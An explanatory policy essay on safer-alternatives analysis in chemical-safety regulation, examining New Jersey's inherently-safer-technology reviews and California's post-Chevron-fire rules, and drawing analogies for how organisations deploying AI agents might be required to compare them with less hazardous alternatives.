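# Safer-alternatives analysis as a model for AI deployment rules

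## What a safer-alternatives requirement is

A safer-alternatives requirement makes an organisation look for less hazardous ways of reaching its goal. The best-known examples are in chemical-safety law. Some of these rules oblige a plant to adopt a safer method if it finds one. Others require the plant only to look for alternatives and record what it found, after which it may carry on as before. Legislators could put a similar duty on organisations that use AI, and whether that would be worthwhile depends a good deal on how such duties work.

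A wastewater plant has to kill the remaining germs in treated water before releasing it into a river. The traditional method is to inject chlorine gas, which is cheap and can be stored for a long time as a pressurized liquid. *Securing Wastewater Facilities* (2007), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, explains that if the liquid escapes, it quickly becomes a gas that can kill people who inhale it. The main alternative is sodium hypochlorite, essentially strong household bleach. Spilled bleach stays liquid, so workers can contain and recover it. But it costs more than chlorine gas and decays quickly in sunlight or at the wrong temperature, and a plant may need a special building to store it. Large plants that had stopped using gas, or planned to, reported conversion costs from about $650,000 to just over $13 million.

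A hazard is something that could do harm, such as the toxicity of chlorine. *Inherently Safer Design*, by the chemical engineer Dennis Hendershot (2004), treats a hazard as a property of a material or of the conditions of its use, which can't be removed without changing one or the other. Risk combines how likely the harm is with how bad it would be, and the EU's AI Act defines it in nearly the same words (European Commission, *Article 3*). A plant with sound valves, leak detectors and trained staff runs a lower risk than a careless plant with an identical tank of chlorine. The hazard is the same at both plants, because the chlorine would be equally deadly if every precaution failed.

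### Inherent safety and added safeguards

Engineers have long known that it can be better to remove a hazard than to guard against it. An article from AIChE, the American professional body for chemical engineers, gives the example of building a village on high ground instead of behind dikes. According to the article, the 1974 explosion at the Flixborough chemical works in England prompted the first clear statement of the idea for chemical plants. Trevor Kletz, a safety specialist at the British company ICI, made that statement in a 1977 lecture titled "What You Don't Have, Can't Leak".

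Kletz wanted designers to ask whether a plant needed its large stocks of flammable or toxic material, its high temperatures and its high pressures before they set about controlling them. In a passage that Hendershot reprints in the engineering magazine CEP (2012), Kletz rejects any ban on large stocks and accepts that alternatives would take time and often prove impossible. Kletz's complaint was that "we have given no conscious thought to the size of the inventory", meaning the amount of hazardous material on site. A legal duty to consider alternatives may be enough to change things if plants keep hazardous processes because nobody has thought about them, but it probably won't be if the reason is that the alternatives cost more.

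An inherently safer technology is a process or design that removes or shrinks the hazard itself. Engineers usually list four strategies for finding one, and Hendershot's two articles supply the definitions and examples:

- Minimise: keep less of the hazardous material. A European company that had stored many tons of phosgene, a toxic gas, developed a process that makes it only when the next stage of production needs it.
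- Substitute: use something less hazardous. A public swimming pool can disinfect its water with a solid chlorine compound instead of cylinders of gas.
- Moderate: use the material in a milder form or under milder conditions. Replacing pure ammonia with a 28 per cent solution in water cut the distance that a dangerous cloud could travel after a leak, by a factor of up to ten.
- Simplify: take out complexity that leads people into error. A badly laid-out kitchen stove invites mistakes, and Hendershot once worked in a plant whose control room had the same design fault.

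Add-on safeguards leave the hazard in place and limit its effects. Engineers divide them into passive, active and procedural ones, and a lawn mower has all three. The metal deck over the blade is passive because it protects the user's feet just by being there. The switch that disengages the blade when the user lets go of the handle is active, because it has to detect a condition and respond. Telling the user to wear steel-toed shoes is procedural, and works only if the user does it. A string trimmer would be inherently safer because it has no blade. Inherent measures are usually the most reliable, followed by passive, active and then procedural ones, but most plants need a mixture.

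The boundaries between these types are not always clear. For example, a reactor strong enough to contain a runaway reaction could be considered inherently safe, or just to have a good passive safeguard. Hendershot argues in CEP that the label doesn't matter if the design is appropriate. That is reasonable for an engineer, but a legislator can less easily ignore the label, because a plant required to consider "inherently safer" options needs to know which options count.

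A second complication is that a process is safer only with respect to a particular hazard. Early refrigerators used ammonia, which is toxic and flammable, and sometimes sulphur dioxide, which is toxic and corrosive. In the 1930s manufacturers replaced them with chlorofluorocarbons to avoid those hazards, but the new chemicals were later found to damage the environment. Reducing one hazard in a way that creates or moves another is called risk shifting. Bleach can also create hazards. WaterTechOnline's *Comparison of disinfection alternatives* describes accidents in which a driver unloaded acid into a bleach tank, or bleach into an acid tank, and produced a massive plume of chlorine gas. GAO also spoke to managers in Maryland who chose ultraviolet lamps over bleach partly because bleach would have meant more delivery trucks on local roads. A comparison therefore has to cover the hazards an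 alternative introduces as well as those it removes.

### How the law uses the idea

A safer-alternatives analysis is a documented comparison of a planned activity with less hazardous ways of achieving the same goal. The US Environmental Protection Agency uses a broader version for chemical plants. In the agency's proposed rule, *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026), the "safer technology and alternatives analysis" covers inherently safer measures as well as passive measures such as blast walls, active measures such as alarms, and procedural measures such as start-up checklists.

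A law that requires a safer-alternatives analysis is a form of management-based regulation. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) distinguishes rules by the stage of a firm's work at which the government intervenes. Technology-based rules apply when the firm acts and specify which equipment or steps it must use. Performance-based rules apply to the output, for example by capping emissions. Management-based rules apply to planning. The firm must study its hazards and draw up a plan that meets general criteria, but it chooses the measures. The United States regulates meat processors this way. Each processor identifies the points in its process where it can control contamination, sets limits for those points and keeps records. It does not need the government to approve its plan in advance.

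Coglianese and Lazer think this approach is most justified where firms differ too much for one technical standard to suit them all, and where officials can't easily measure the harm they want to prevent. Serious chemical accidents seem to meet both conditions. Plants vary widely, and accidents are so rare that a year without one is little evidence that a plant is safe. The firm also knows its own process better than an inspector does.

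Coglianese and Lazer argue that a firm may need a law to make it look for improvements partly because searching costs money. A safer method that also cuts costs may exist, but the firm may never find it because the expected saving doesn't justify the search. Once the law compels the search, the firm might as well use what it finds. But some alternatives would benefit the neighbours and leave the firm worse off, so it would have no commercial reason to adopt them. Coglianese and Lazer accept that regulators may then have to require action as well as planning.

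### Five strengths of duty

How much a rule demands after the search varies widely. The chlorine-using plant gives a sense of the range:

1. Advice. An agency recommends that plants consider bleach or ultraviolet light. A plant that ignores the recommendation breaks no law.
2. Analyse and file. The plant must compare the options and put the comparison on record. It owes nobody an explanation for staying with gas.
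3. Analyse and give reasons for refusal. The plant may stay with gas but must justify rejecting the alternatives. It will often rely on a feasibility clause, which is wording that lets a firm reject an alternative as technically or economically impracticable.
4. Prove that no suitable alternative exists before getting permission. The plant may not use gas until it has shown that bleach and ultraviolet light won't do. If the evidence is unclear, the plant loses.
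5. Adopt the alternative. If bleach meets the legal test, the plant must switch.

A law creates an analysis-only duty if it requires companies to analyze safer alternatives but never to switch to one, even if they must also give reasons for their decision. New Jersey has the clearest example. Under the New Jersey Department of Environmental Protection's *Guidance for Toxic Catastrophe Prevention Act (TCPA) Inherently Safer Technology (IST) Review* (2012), a chemical plant does not have to adopt a safer alternative even if it is feasible.

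NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), part of a voluntary framework from the US standards institute, already encourages organisations to consider "viable non-AI alternative systems, approaches, or methods" when they manage AI risks. It also treats the need for an AI solution as something to settle early.

The ranking of these five strengths may not hold in practice. A duty to adopt any "feasible" alternative could achieve very little if every plant can claim that the alternatives cost too much and nobody checks the figures. A duty only to give reasons could achieve more if a well-informed inspector reads them. So it helps to ask five further questions about any rule of this kind.

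A plant's own engineers or outside contractors can search for safer alternatives. The engineers know the process best, but they may be reviewing their own design. GAO found that some large wastewater plants preferred outside contractors for security assessments, despite the higher price, because they valued the contractors' expertise and independence.

How attractive an alternative looks depends on the baseline. Bleach, for example, looks more attractive compared with an unguarded tank of chlorine than with a tank whose detectors and shutdown valves all work. The plant's age matters too, since a design on paper is far cheaper to change than a plant in operation.

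Some of the excuses the rule allows are easy to test. For example, ultraviolet light may not work in cloudy wastewater, and an inspector can measure how cloudy the water is. Claims that switching would cost too much are harder to test, because they depend on which alternative the firm has priced. A plant in Virginia spent about $1.2 million converting to bleach, while the Maryland plant, which is similar in size, expected its ultraviolet system to cost $4 million.

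The check could come from an official who approves the plan, an inspector who visits later, a private auditor, a court or the public, or there could be no check.

The number of completed analyses is not evidence that plants are safer, and even a real improvement may have a cause other than the requirement. Of 206 large wastewater plants that answered an earlier GAO survey, only 85 still used chlorine gas, and 20 of those planned to stop. Many plants had switched voluntarily, at a time of heightened concern about terrorism after September 2001. If a safer-alternatives law had taken effect in 2002, its supporters could easily have credited it with those conversions.

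### The same question for AI

For AI, we must first decide whether the choice at issue is the developer's or the deployer's. The developer is the organisation that builds an AI model or system. EU law calls it the provider, and the European Commission's text extends that term to a company that has a system built and sells it under its own name. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system for its own purposes, such as a hospital that buys software to read scans.

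The systems also differ in kind. A narrow system does one defined task, such as detecting skin cancer. A general-purpose model can do a very wide range of tasks given only instructions. The large language models behind today's chatbots, which learn from huge amounts of text, are a familiar example. An AI agent also plans and takes actions through software tools. *Multi Agency Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Mayer Brown, describes agents as able to interpret information, make decisions and act on their own.

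This variety is the main reason to think that management-based regulation might suit AI. In *Leashes, not guardrails*, Coglianese and Crum (2025) argue that AI's uses are too numerous and change too fast for regulators to write fixed technical rules for all of them. They would instead require firms to document what a system is for and how it could fail, and to keep it under continuous human oversight. A safer-alternatives duty would also require firms to compare the system with other ways of doing the job. Coglianese and Crum allow for exceptions, such as an AI-assisted car brake, which can take the same performance test as any other brake. Where such a test exists, a compulsory study of alternatives would probably add less.

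Suppose a housing association receives repair requests by email. It plans to use an agent, running on a large general-purpose model, that reads each message, opens the tenant's file, books a contractor and sends a reply. Its alternatives might include:

- No AI: tenants choose the type of repair from a menu on a web form.
- Fixed rules: simple software sends every message containing the word "leak" to the emergency desk.
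- A narrow system: a program trained only on past repair requests passes each message to the right team.
- A smaller model: a less capable general-purpose model does the same work as the large one.
- The same model with less access: the large model suggests a category, but cannot open files, book contractors or send email.

Advice from national cyber-security agencies would add the option of dropping the task. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* (2026), six agencies from five countries suggest that organisations consider "a full spectrum of solutions" for repetitive work, including cutting back or eliminating low-value processes.

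The chemical strategies carry over reasonably well to AI. Using a web form, fixed rules or a narrow system instead of the model would be substitution. Cutting the model's access is close to minimising. Security engineers call this least privilege, the rule that a program or user gets only the access its task needs. For example, an agent without email access cannot email a tenant's details to a stranger, whatever goes wrong inside it. A filter that scans outgoing messages would be an active safeguard, and requiring staff to read them before they are sent would be a procedural one.

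Halving the amount of chlorine reduces the hazard, but a smaller model may misread more messages even if it could do less damage with the tools it has. The option without AI also has hazards. Coglianese and Crum want regulators to compare an AI system's mistakes with those of the existing arrangements, which rely on people who also make mistakes. For the housing association, that means counting the gas leaks that tenants would report under "heating" on the web form.

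## New Jersey: chemical plants must study alternatives but need not adopt them

New Jersey is densely populated and has a large chemical industry. After a disaster at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, the state passed the Toxic Catastrophe Prevention Act. The Act requires facilities to manage their risks under state supervision if they hold more than a set amount of an "extraordinarily hazardous substance", such as chlorine or ammonia. Serious accidents still happened. Claims Journal's *N.J. Mandates Safety Reviews for Facilities with Hazardous Chemicals* (2008) describes a vat explosion that killed five workers in Lodi in 1995.

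The state first required plants to consider inherently safer technology in 2003, but only for newly built processes. In November 2005 it issued security standards for the whole chemical industry. According to PCI Magazine's *New Jersey Legislates to Protect Plants Against Terrorist Attacks*, 140 facilities had to comply with the standards, and the 43 that also came under the Act had to review safer alternatives within four months.

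In May 2008 the state's Department of Environmental Protection extended the duty to every facility under the Act, adding refineries, power stations, water-treatment works and food plants that use ammonia for refrigeration. Claims Journal put the total at 89 facilities. A plant can face a fine for failing to carry out the review, but it does not have to change anything as a result of the review.

### What a review must contain

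Under the *Inherently safer technology review* section of the New Jersey Administrative Code, the owner first assembles a team with expertise in seven areas, including chemistry, process controls, maintenance and operations. The members can be the plant's own staff. In a sample report by the New Jersey Department of Environmental Protection, five of the six reviewers work for the company, and one of them developed the process under review.

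The team then looks for options under the four usual strategies, though it only has to consider technology that is already on the market.

The team decides whether each option is feasible. The New Jersey Administrative Code's *State definitions* define feasible as "capable of being successfully accomplished", taking into account environmental, health and safety, legal, technological and economic factors. This definition could excuse almost anything, but the department's guidance narrows it. If similar plants already use an option successfully, it is generally feasible unless the plant can point to unusual circumstances. A plant that objects to the cost must provide a cost-benefit analysis. In slides for its *Inherently Safer Technology Workshop* (2008), the department told owners that the test was not whether their own facility could afford the change.

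Finally, the plant writes a report. It lists the safer technologies already in place, the new ones the team identified, the ones the plant will adopt and when, and the ones it considers infeasible. The plant must give written reasons, with figures, for every option it calls infeasible. The rule doesn't require it to explain why it rejected a feasible option, although Lisa Jackson, who ran the department in 2008, expected companies to have to explain their decisions either way.

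Where a law compels firms to adopt safer methods, a firm can avoid adopting one by showing that it is infeasible. A New Jersey plant may reject even a feasible method, so calling one infeasible under the feasibility clause only creates more paperwork. The plant may still want to do so because of legal liability. Jackson argued that a company that had considered and rejected a safer method would be exposed if something later went wrong, and that this would push many companies to adopt one. The same fear gives a company that has decided against a method a good reason to record it as infeasible.

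Officials read the report at the plant's next annual inspection, or before a new process starts. If the plant claims an option is infeasible and officials aren't convinced, they treat it as feasible, but the plant still doesn't have to adopt it.

Outsiders may see less of the reviews. PEER, an association of public employees who work on the environment, complained in its press release *New Jersey Chemical Plant Plan Has Only Voluntary Standards* that the state kept the reviews secret from workers and the public. The written rule is narrower. It lets owners ask the department to withhold trade secrets and security information, but they must justify the request if a member of the public asks to see the material.

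Plants must update the review at least every five years, and sooner if they make a major change. Each update must cover technologies that have appeared since the last one.

### Two rounds of results

The department has summarised the results twice. The *Inherently Safer Technology (IST) Implementation Summary* (2010) covers 85 reports facilities had submitted since August 2008. The *Inherently Safer Technology (IST) Implementation Summary/Update* (2022) covers 91 reports from 2016 to mid-2021. In the table below, "acting" means a facility had put in place or scheduled at least one new measure.

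| Sector | 2010: reports | 2010: facilities acting | 2010: measures | 2022: reports | 2022: facilities acting | 2022: measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 41 | 18 (44%) | 77 | 27 | 16 (59%) | 65 |
| Food | 14 | 9 (64%) | 35 | 16 | 5 (31%) | 12 |
| Water and wastewater | 13 | 7 (54%) | 15 | 9 | 2 (22%) | 3 |
| Power | 6 | 1 (17%) | 1 | 3 | 1 (33%) | 1 |
| Refineries | 4 | 2 (50%) | 6 | 2 | 1 (50%) | 5 |
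| Other | 7 | 4 (57%) | 9 | 34 | 12 (35%) | 32 |
| Total | 85 | 41 (48%) | 143 | 91 | 37 (41%) | 118 |

The department's own 2010 table gives refineries 10 measures, but its text says six, and only six fits the total of 143.

In the first round, two water-treatment facilities replaced chlorine with bleach and so left the programme. In the later round, no facility stopped using a hazardous substance as a direct result of its review.

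The overall share of facilities acting fell only slightly, from 48% to 41%, but it fell by more than half among food and water plants and rose among chemical plants. Any single row is weak evidence on its own, because one more or one fewer water plant acting would change that sector's 2022 figure by 11 percentage points.

The mix of facilities also changed. There were far fewer chemical plants and many more sites in the "other" group, which includes warehouses and packaging plants. One site in that group accounts for 17 of the 118 measures.

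Both totals include planned measures as well as completed ones. The 2022 figure for chemical plants covers measures from the previous five years and measures due in the next five, so it still includes projects that plants later drop.

### What counted as inherently safer

The number of measures is a poor guide to how much hazard the plants removed, because the department counted very different things. Its summaries give examples instead of full lists, so it isn't possible to work out what share of the measures removed a hazard. But the examples can be sorted into the usual engineering categories:

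| Type | Examples from 2010 | Examples from 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Removes or shrinks the hazard | Bleach instead of chlorine; making acetylene on site instead of storing it in bulk; a planned cut in chlorine stocks; a planned switch from pure ammonia to ammonia in water | Removing unneeded piping and equipment |
| Passive safeguard | Better pipe materials; indoor containment for storage vessels | Corrosion-resistant piping; secondary containment for spills |
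| Active safeguard | Leak detectors; automatic shutdown; interlocks, which block unsafe operations; closed-circuit television | Leak detectors; alarms; foam and water-spray systems; a scrubber to clean escaped gas from the air |
| Procedural safeguard | Valve labels; revised procedures; a training simulator | Uniform pipe labels |

A few examples fall between the categories. A pump without seals, for instance, has one less place to leak, but the plant still pumps the same chemical. Even so, none of the 2022 examples clearly reduces a plant's stock of a hazardous substance.

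Leak detectors qualify because the legal definition covers any principle or technique that can "minimize or eliminate the potential" for a release. The last of the rule's four strategies is also broad. Engineers usually call it simplification, but New Jersey defines it as designing equipment and processes to minimise failures and human error, which a plant can do by adding backup power or labels.

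Engineers define inherently safer technology more narrowly, and so do training slides by Chilworth Technology on the state's own website. But at its 2008 workshop, the department told plants to apply the idea to their safeguards as well, since some safeguards may be "inherently safer" than others. That is reasonable advice for choosing between safeguards, but it makes it easy to count any safeguard as inherently safer technology.

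The department's sample report, on an imaginary chlorine plant, lists detectors, alarms and bulletproof windows among the inherently safer technologies "already present". The reviewers then identify three new options. They reject two of them, a different chemical and smaller containers, as infeasible and choose the third, a scrubber. The department describes the sample as very simplistic, but gave it to plants as the model to follow.

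Safeguards can save lives, and a plant may be right to buy a scrubber. But if the scrubber counts as inherent safety, the plant can report progress on inherent safety while storing as much chlorine as before. An AI rule with a similarly loose definition would have the same weakness. The housing association could list a filter on outgoing messages and a staff training course as its safer alternatives, without ever asking whether its agent needed to open tenants' files.

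At a 2006 hearing, which the Senate Committee on Environment and Public Works published as *Inherently Safer Technology in the Context of Chemical Site Security* (2009), Senator James Inhofe argued that inherently safer technology is not a "thing" that legislation can readily define, measure and regulate. New Jersey's experience suggests he was right that it is hard to define, but measuring it looks easier. To calculate fees, the state already expresses each plant's stock of a hazardous substance as a multiple of the amount that brings the plant under the Act. The department could have published how those multiples changed between reviews, which would at least have shown whether stocks were shrinking.

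### Ammonia and its substitutes

Storing less of one substance doesn't necessarily make a plant safer overall. The National Research Council's *The Use and Storage of Methyl Isocyanate (MIC) at Bayer CropScience* (2012) cites a definition of inherently safer technology written for the US Department of Homeland Security. Under that definition, a comparison should specify where the hazard is and who could be affected, because a change may transfer risk from one group of people to another.

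In both rounds, for example, several New Jersey food plants declined to replace ammonia with hydrochlorofluorocarbons or hydrofluorocarbons because these refrigerants can contribute to global warming or damage the ozone layer. Plants also considered carbon dioxide, alone or combined with ammonia. In 2010 they objected to the cost. By 2022 they also pointed out that carbon dioxide systems run at higher pressure and increase the danger of suffocation.

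Different people bear these risks. A cloud of ammonia can drift beyond the plant, suffocation mainly threatens people inside it, and the damage from greenhouse gases is global. Engineers can estimate each harm, but someone still has to decide how much weight to give it. Chemical Processing's *A New Spin on Safety* likewise says of process design in general that an alternative is very unlikely to be safer in every respect, so choosing the best design involves judging which characteristics matter most.

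Risk shifting can therefore be a sound reason to reject an alternative, but it is also a convenient excuse. If a plant rejects an option because it would increase or move the risk, the department's guidance sensibly requires it to document how likely and how serious accidents would be with and without that option. In the sample report, smaller chlorine cylinders would need changing more often, which could make a leak more likely. The plant can call them infeasible only if it shows that the overall risk would go up.

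The summaries include no such figures for carbon dioxide refrigeration, so it is hard to know whether the pressure and suffocation hazards really outweighed the benefits of removing ammonia, or whether the plants had already ruled out the change because of cost.

### Cost as a reason for refusal

In both summaries, the department concluded that a few facilities had identified further measures but rejected them, mainly for economic reasons. The food plants said that switching to carbon dioxide would mean replacing the entire refrigeration system. One refinery rejected substitutes for hydrogen fluoride, a highly toxic chemical, as too expensive, although refineries in other states already used one of them. Under the department's guidance, an option is generally feasible if it has been used successfully elsewhere. But officials could not have ordered the refinery to switch even if they had rejected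 its argument.

Reviews every five years are poorly timed, because they will often come when an existing plant has no other reason to replace working equipment.

Some plants gave reasons other than cost. The power stations said they needed no further measures because, with their existing ones, a release would have little or no effect beyond the site. Water plants that still used chlorine had identified alternatives by 2010 but reported no plans to adopt them, and the department's summary gives no reason. In 2022 the department reported that plants often considered the common alternatives less effective or likely to cause other problems.

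PEER objected to letting companies use economic grounds at all, arguing that this put profit margins ahead of public safety. The industry's Chemistry Council praised the department for requiring only reviews. Plants found improvements they were willing to pay for but made few expensive changes that would mostly have benefited their neighbours, which is roughly what one would expect from Coglianese and Lazer's argument.

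### How much the reviews changed

The department considers the rule a success. In its 2010 summary, it stresses that about half the plants found something new to do even after twenty years in a programme to reduce risk. In the later round, after thirty years, about 40% did. This is some evidence against the American Chemistry Council's complaint, reported by Claims Journal, that plants were just documenting what they already considered.

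The lack of substitutions in the later round is also weaker evidence against the programme than it appears. Many plants had made the easier changes before 2008. The department's workshop slides describe wastewater plants that had switched from chlorine to bleach, and a facility that had replaced bulk storage of liquid sulphur trioxide with on-site production. Plants that give up their only listed substance also leave the programme, as the two water-treatment facilities did, so difficult cases make up a larger share of later rounds.

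But it is hard to tell how many of the measures the rule caused. The figures come from the plants' own reports. The department also encourages plants to have the same team do the review and the regular hazard analysis together, and that analysis could easily have led to many of the same leak detectors and alarms.

The evidence also lacks a comparison group of similar plants without the duty. Inhofe told the 2006 hearing that 284 facilities in 47 states had made changes of this kind without a federal requirement. Neither summary reports accident rates, which were later disputed in the debate over the federal rule. On this evidence, the reviews probably led some plants to add safeguards sooner, but there is little sign that they persuaded many to give up a hazardous substance.

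One of the largest reductions in hazard doesn't clearly belong in either total. A paper mill in Spotswood used to receive chlorine in 90-ton rail cars, and Claims Journal reported that its worst possible accident could have endangered more than a million people. The mill switched to chlorine dioxide, which it could make on site as needed, and stopped storing chlorine in June 2007. The state had proposed the new rule two months earlier, and it took effect in May 2008. If the mill switched because it expected the rule, the state's figures understate the rule's effect, but the mill may have already decided to switch and would then have done so without any rule.

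## California: what a refinery fire showed about alternatives reviews

Contra Costa County, across the bay from San Francisco, has several oil refineries and chemical plants. *Applying Inherently Safer Systems*, a paper on the county's experience, describes the accidents that led the county to regulate these plants more strictly. Six people died in three accidents, and more than 20,000 people sought medical attention after a single release. The county's Industrial Safety Ordinance took effect in January 1999. Unlike New Jersey's rule, it required plants to adopt safer alternatives where feasible as well as look for them. Richmond, a city in the county, copied the ordinance. In 2012, a corroded pipe burst at a Richmond refinery that had completed its alternatives review and passed an inspection.

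### The ordinance before the fire

According to Contra Costa Health's *Industrial Safety Ordinance* page, the ordinance applies to refineries and chemical plants that must file a federal risk management plan and that run at least one process in the most strictly regulated federal category. It applies only outside the county's cities, where it covered seven plants in 2013, five of them refineries. The city of Richmond passed an almost identical ordinance in 2001 that covers Chevron's refinery, and county engineers do the inspections for the city.

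The U.S. Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, examined the wording of both ordinances after the fire. Its *Interim Investigation Report Chevron Richmond Refinery Fire* (2013) quotes their definition of inherently safer systems as feasible alternatives that work by modifying a process "rather than adding external layers of protection". This is narrower than New Jersey's definition, under which a plant could count a new leak detector.

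A plant had to "consider" such systems when it acted on the results of its regular hazard analysis and when it designed a new process. It then had to "select and implement" them "to the greatest extent feasible". If it concluded a system was not feasible, it had to document why in meaningful detail.

### The pipe

The pipe that burst on August 6, 2012 carried hot oil away from a distillation column, which separates crude oil into different products. Sulphur compounds in hot oil react with the iron in steel and gradually thin the pipe wall. Engineers first saw this process, called sulfidation corrosion, in the late 1800s. Its speed depends heavily on the type of steel. Carbon steel corrodes about 125 times as fast as stainless steel, and steel with 9% chromium corrodes about 15 times as fast. Carbon steel with very little silicon can corrode up to 16 times as fast as carbon steel with more.

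The section that failed was 52 inches long, dated from 1976 and contained almost no silicon. Near the rupture, its wall had lost about 90% of its original thickness and was thinner than a dime.

The oil formed a vapour cloud that engulfed 19 employees and caught fire about two minutes later. All of them escaped, including a firefighter who left a fire engine through the flames. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Final Investigation Report Chevron Richmond Refinery Pipe Rupture and Fire* (2015) records six minor injuries among employees. In the following weeks, about 15,000 people from the surrounding area sought treatment for problems such as chest pain, headaches and difficulty breathing, and hospitals admitted about 20 of them.

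Chevron's own specialists had seen the danger. In the ten years before the fire, they made at least six recommendations to inspect the line more thoroughly or replace it with better steel:

- 2002: An inspector found that the 52-inch section had lost a third of its wall, and recommended chromium steel at the next major shutdown. Management praised the work as "a save".
- 2006: A team of engineers and other specialists recommended inspecting the entire line.
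- 2007: At the shutdown, the inspector recommended replacing the entire line. The refinery replaced only the part beyond the pumps.
- 2009: Chevron's central technical experts recommended measuring every piece of high-risk pipe. The refinery's materials staff ranked this line as high risk and asked to replace it instead. The refinery turned down the replacement and never did the measurements either.
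- 2011: Before the next shutdown, two groups of staff separately recommended better steel. The refinery again left the section in place.

The shutdown planners relied on measurements suggesting that the pipe would last. But those measurements came mainly from elbows and other fittings, which usually contain more silicon and corrode more slowly than straight pipe. Nobody measured the 52-inch section again after 2002.

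### The review that missed it

The refinery reviewed this part of the plant for inherently safer systems in 2009, as part of its regular hazard analysis. The team used a county checklist meant to start a discussion. It answered the item "Use corrosion resistant material?" by saying that the piping had "a conservative wall thickness and an appropriate corrosion allowance", meaning extra metal to allow for wear, and did not mention better steel. It answered an item about less hazardous raw materials by saying that those in use were "of minimal hazard".

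The review led to three recommendations, all of which began with the word "consider" and none of which dealt with corrosion or pipe materials. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board called the review a "check-the-box" exercise and found neither documented analysis behind the answers nor a record of any safer alternative.

Part of the problem was that the people who had done the hazard analysis also filled in the checklist, although the county's guidance advised bringing in others with the right expertise. Their analysis had not listed corrosion as a possible cause of a leak in this line. Chevron employed people who had written industry papers on sulfidation corrosion, but they were not on the team.

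The Board also blamed the ordinance's wording, because a plant can "consider" something without analysing it properly. That seems right, but the ordinance also required plants to adopt feasible alternatives. The larger gap was that a plant had to justify rejecting an alternative but did not have to justify claiming that its existing equipment was already safe enough. Chevron answered the checklist by describing the equipment it had, so it never identified an alternative that it would have had to adopt or reject.

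Any duty to adopt has this weakness, because a firm that must act on whatever it finds has a reason not to look very hard. New Jersey's plants could list an alternative and then reject it, so they had less to lose from a thorough search.

The timing of reviews also mattered, because the ordinance required them during hazard analyses and before new construction, but not for repairs, rebuilds or changes to existing equipment. The refinery made its decisions about the pipe while planning major shutdowns, when the pipe would have been easiest to replace. In 2011 it replaced part of a neighbouring line that had thinned from the same corrosion, and used carbon steel again.

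County engineers audited the refinery in 2011 and concluded that its reviews met the requirements. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Regulatory Report Chevron Richmond Refinery Pipe Rupture and Fire* (2014) helps explain why. The county had five engineers for about 45 facilities, and only two had worked in a refinery. The engineers could suggest improvements beyond the legal minimum, but told the Board they did not do this enough. They mostly checked whether a plant had completed each required step, and the Board found no mention of sulfidation corrosion in their audit.

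An organisation that uses AI could complete a checklist in the same way. The housing association might answer a question about whether its repairs agent could work with less access by saying that the agent's access is "appropriate to its role". An inspector checking against a list of required answers would find nothing missing, although nobody had compared the agent with any alternative.

### Whether a better review would have prevented the fire

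The Board calls chromium steel inherently safer with respect to this kind of corrosion. The ordinance's definition probably covers it too, since changing the steel alters the equipment instead of adding a layer around it. Still, the classification is not obvious, because the pipe would have carried the same hot oil and engineers would often class a tougher pipe as a passive safeguard.

Pipes made of better steel still need inspection. In February 2012 a 9% chromium steel pipe at a BP refinery in Washington State failed from sulfidation corrosion where corrosive vapour had collected and nobody was measuring the thickness of the wall. At Richmond, measuring every piece of the line would very likely have revealed the thin section, even without a study of alternatives.

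Chevron's managers had also turned down better steel several times, so they might have ignored another recommendation. But a recommendation in the official review would have carried more legal weight, because Chevron would have had to replace the pipe or document why it couldn't. The fire is strong evidence that a company can complete a required review without learning anything from it, and weaker evidence that a good review would have led Chevron to replace the pipe.

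Chevron rebuilt the line in 9% chromium steel, again without a documented review. A nearly identical Chevron refinery in El Segundo had used stainless steel for part of the equivalent line. The Richmond refinery said stainless steel was prone to a different kind of cracking. Rejecting it may have been a sound way to avoid risk shifting, but that is hard for an outsider to judge without a written comparison.

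### The rules after the fire

The county amended its ordinance in June 2014. The current text, Contra Costa County's *Risk Management* chapter, requires an inherently safer systems analysis of every existing covered process every five years. Plants must also do one when they design a new process, respond to a hazard analysis or propose a major change that could lead to a serious accident. Each analysis needs a written report that describes the systems studied, gives reasons for the conclusions and sets a timetable for any recommended changes.

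The state then wrote its own rule for refineries, which took effect on October 1, 2017. The California Department of Industrial Relations' *Process Safety Management for Petroleum Refineries* requires a "hierarchy of hazard controls analysis". The refinery's team must consider five types of measure in order of preference:

1. First-order inherent safety eliminates a hazard, for example by replacing a toxic chemical with a non-toxic one.
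2. Second-order inherent safety makes a hazard less severe or a release less likely without add-on devices, for example by running a process at ordinary temperature and pressure.
3. Passive safeguards include a wall around a storage tank.
4. Active safeguards include a switch that stops a pump when a tank is too full.
5. Procedural safeguards include rules for welding near flammable material.

The team must recommend eliminating hazards "to the greatest extent feasible" before reducing them, and must address the remaining risk with safeguards in the same order. A refinery can still add alarms, but it can't present them as inherent safety the way New Jersey's plants could.

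The rule is also more specific about who does the work. The team must include people with expertise in engineering and operations, someone who knows the method, and at least one employee who currently operates the process. It must consult specialists in corrosion and similar damage "as necessary". It must also analyse published information on measures that other refineries already use or that government agencies have recommended.

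A separate "damage mechanism review" addresses the Richmond failure more directly. For each process where corrosion or similar damage can occur, a team that includes experts in pipe inspection and damage must determine whether the materials are suitable and resistant to that damage. This review might have done more to prevent the Richmond pipe failure than a general search for safer alternatives, because it requires experts to answer a specific question about the materials.

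### When a plant may refuse

Under the county's amended ordinance, a plant must implement each safer system in its report to the greatest extent feasible. To refuse one, it must convince the county with evidence that the system isn't feasible, and it can't rely only on lower profits or higher costs. A Contra Costa Health document shows that the county had already restricted claims of "financial infeasibility" under the earlier wording. But economic factors still count in deciding what is "feasible", so a plant can cite cost alongside other reasons for a refusal.

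The state rule is similar. As adopted in 2017, it let a refinery reject a recommendation by showing in writing that the analysis contained material factual errors, that the recommendation was not relevant to process safety, or that it was infeasible. Cost alone did not make a recommendation infeasible.

Both rules therefore require refineries to adopt feasible measures, not just analyse them, and to give reasons for refusing any. The refinery still makes the first decision. Cal/OSHA (2017), the state's workplace safety regulator, told employers in slides that they had "ultimate decision making authority" and had to document their decisions. Inspectors have to be able to recognise a weak reason for refusing, and both rules depend on the company's own team to write down the safer option.

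The Board had wanted California to go further and adopt a "safety case" system, as used for some hazardous industries in Britain, Australia and Norway. Under this system, a company must show a regulator that it has reduced risks as far as is reasonably practicable. The Board stressed that the system works only if the regulator's staff have skills comparable to the industry's, which would be expensive.

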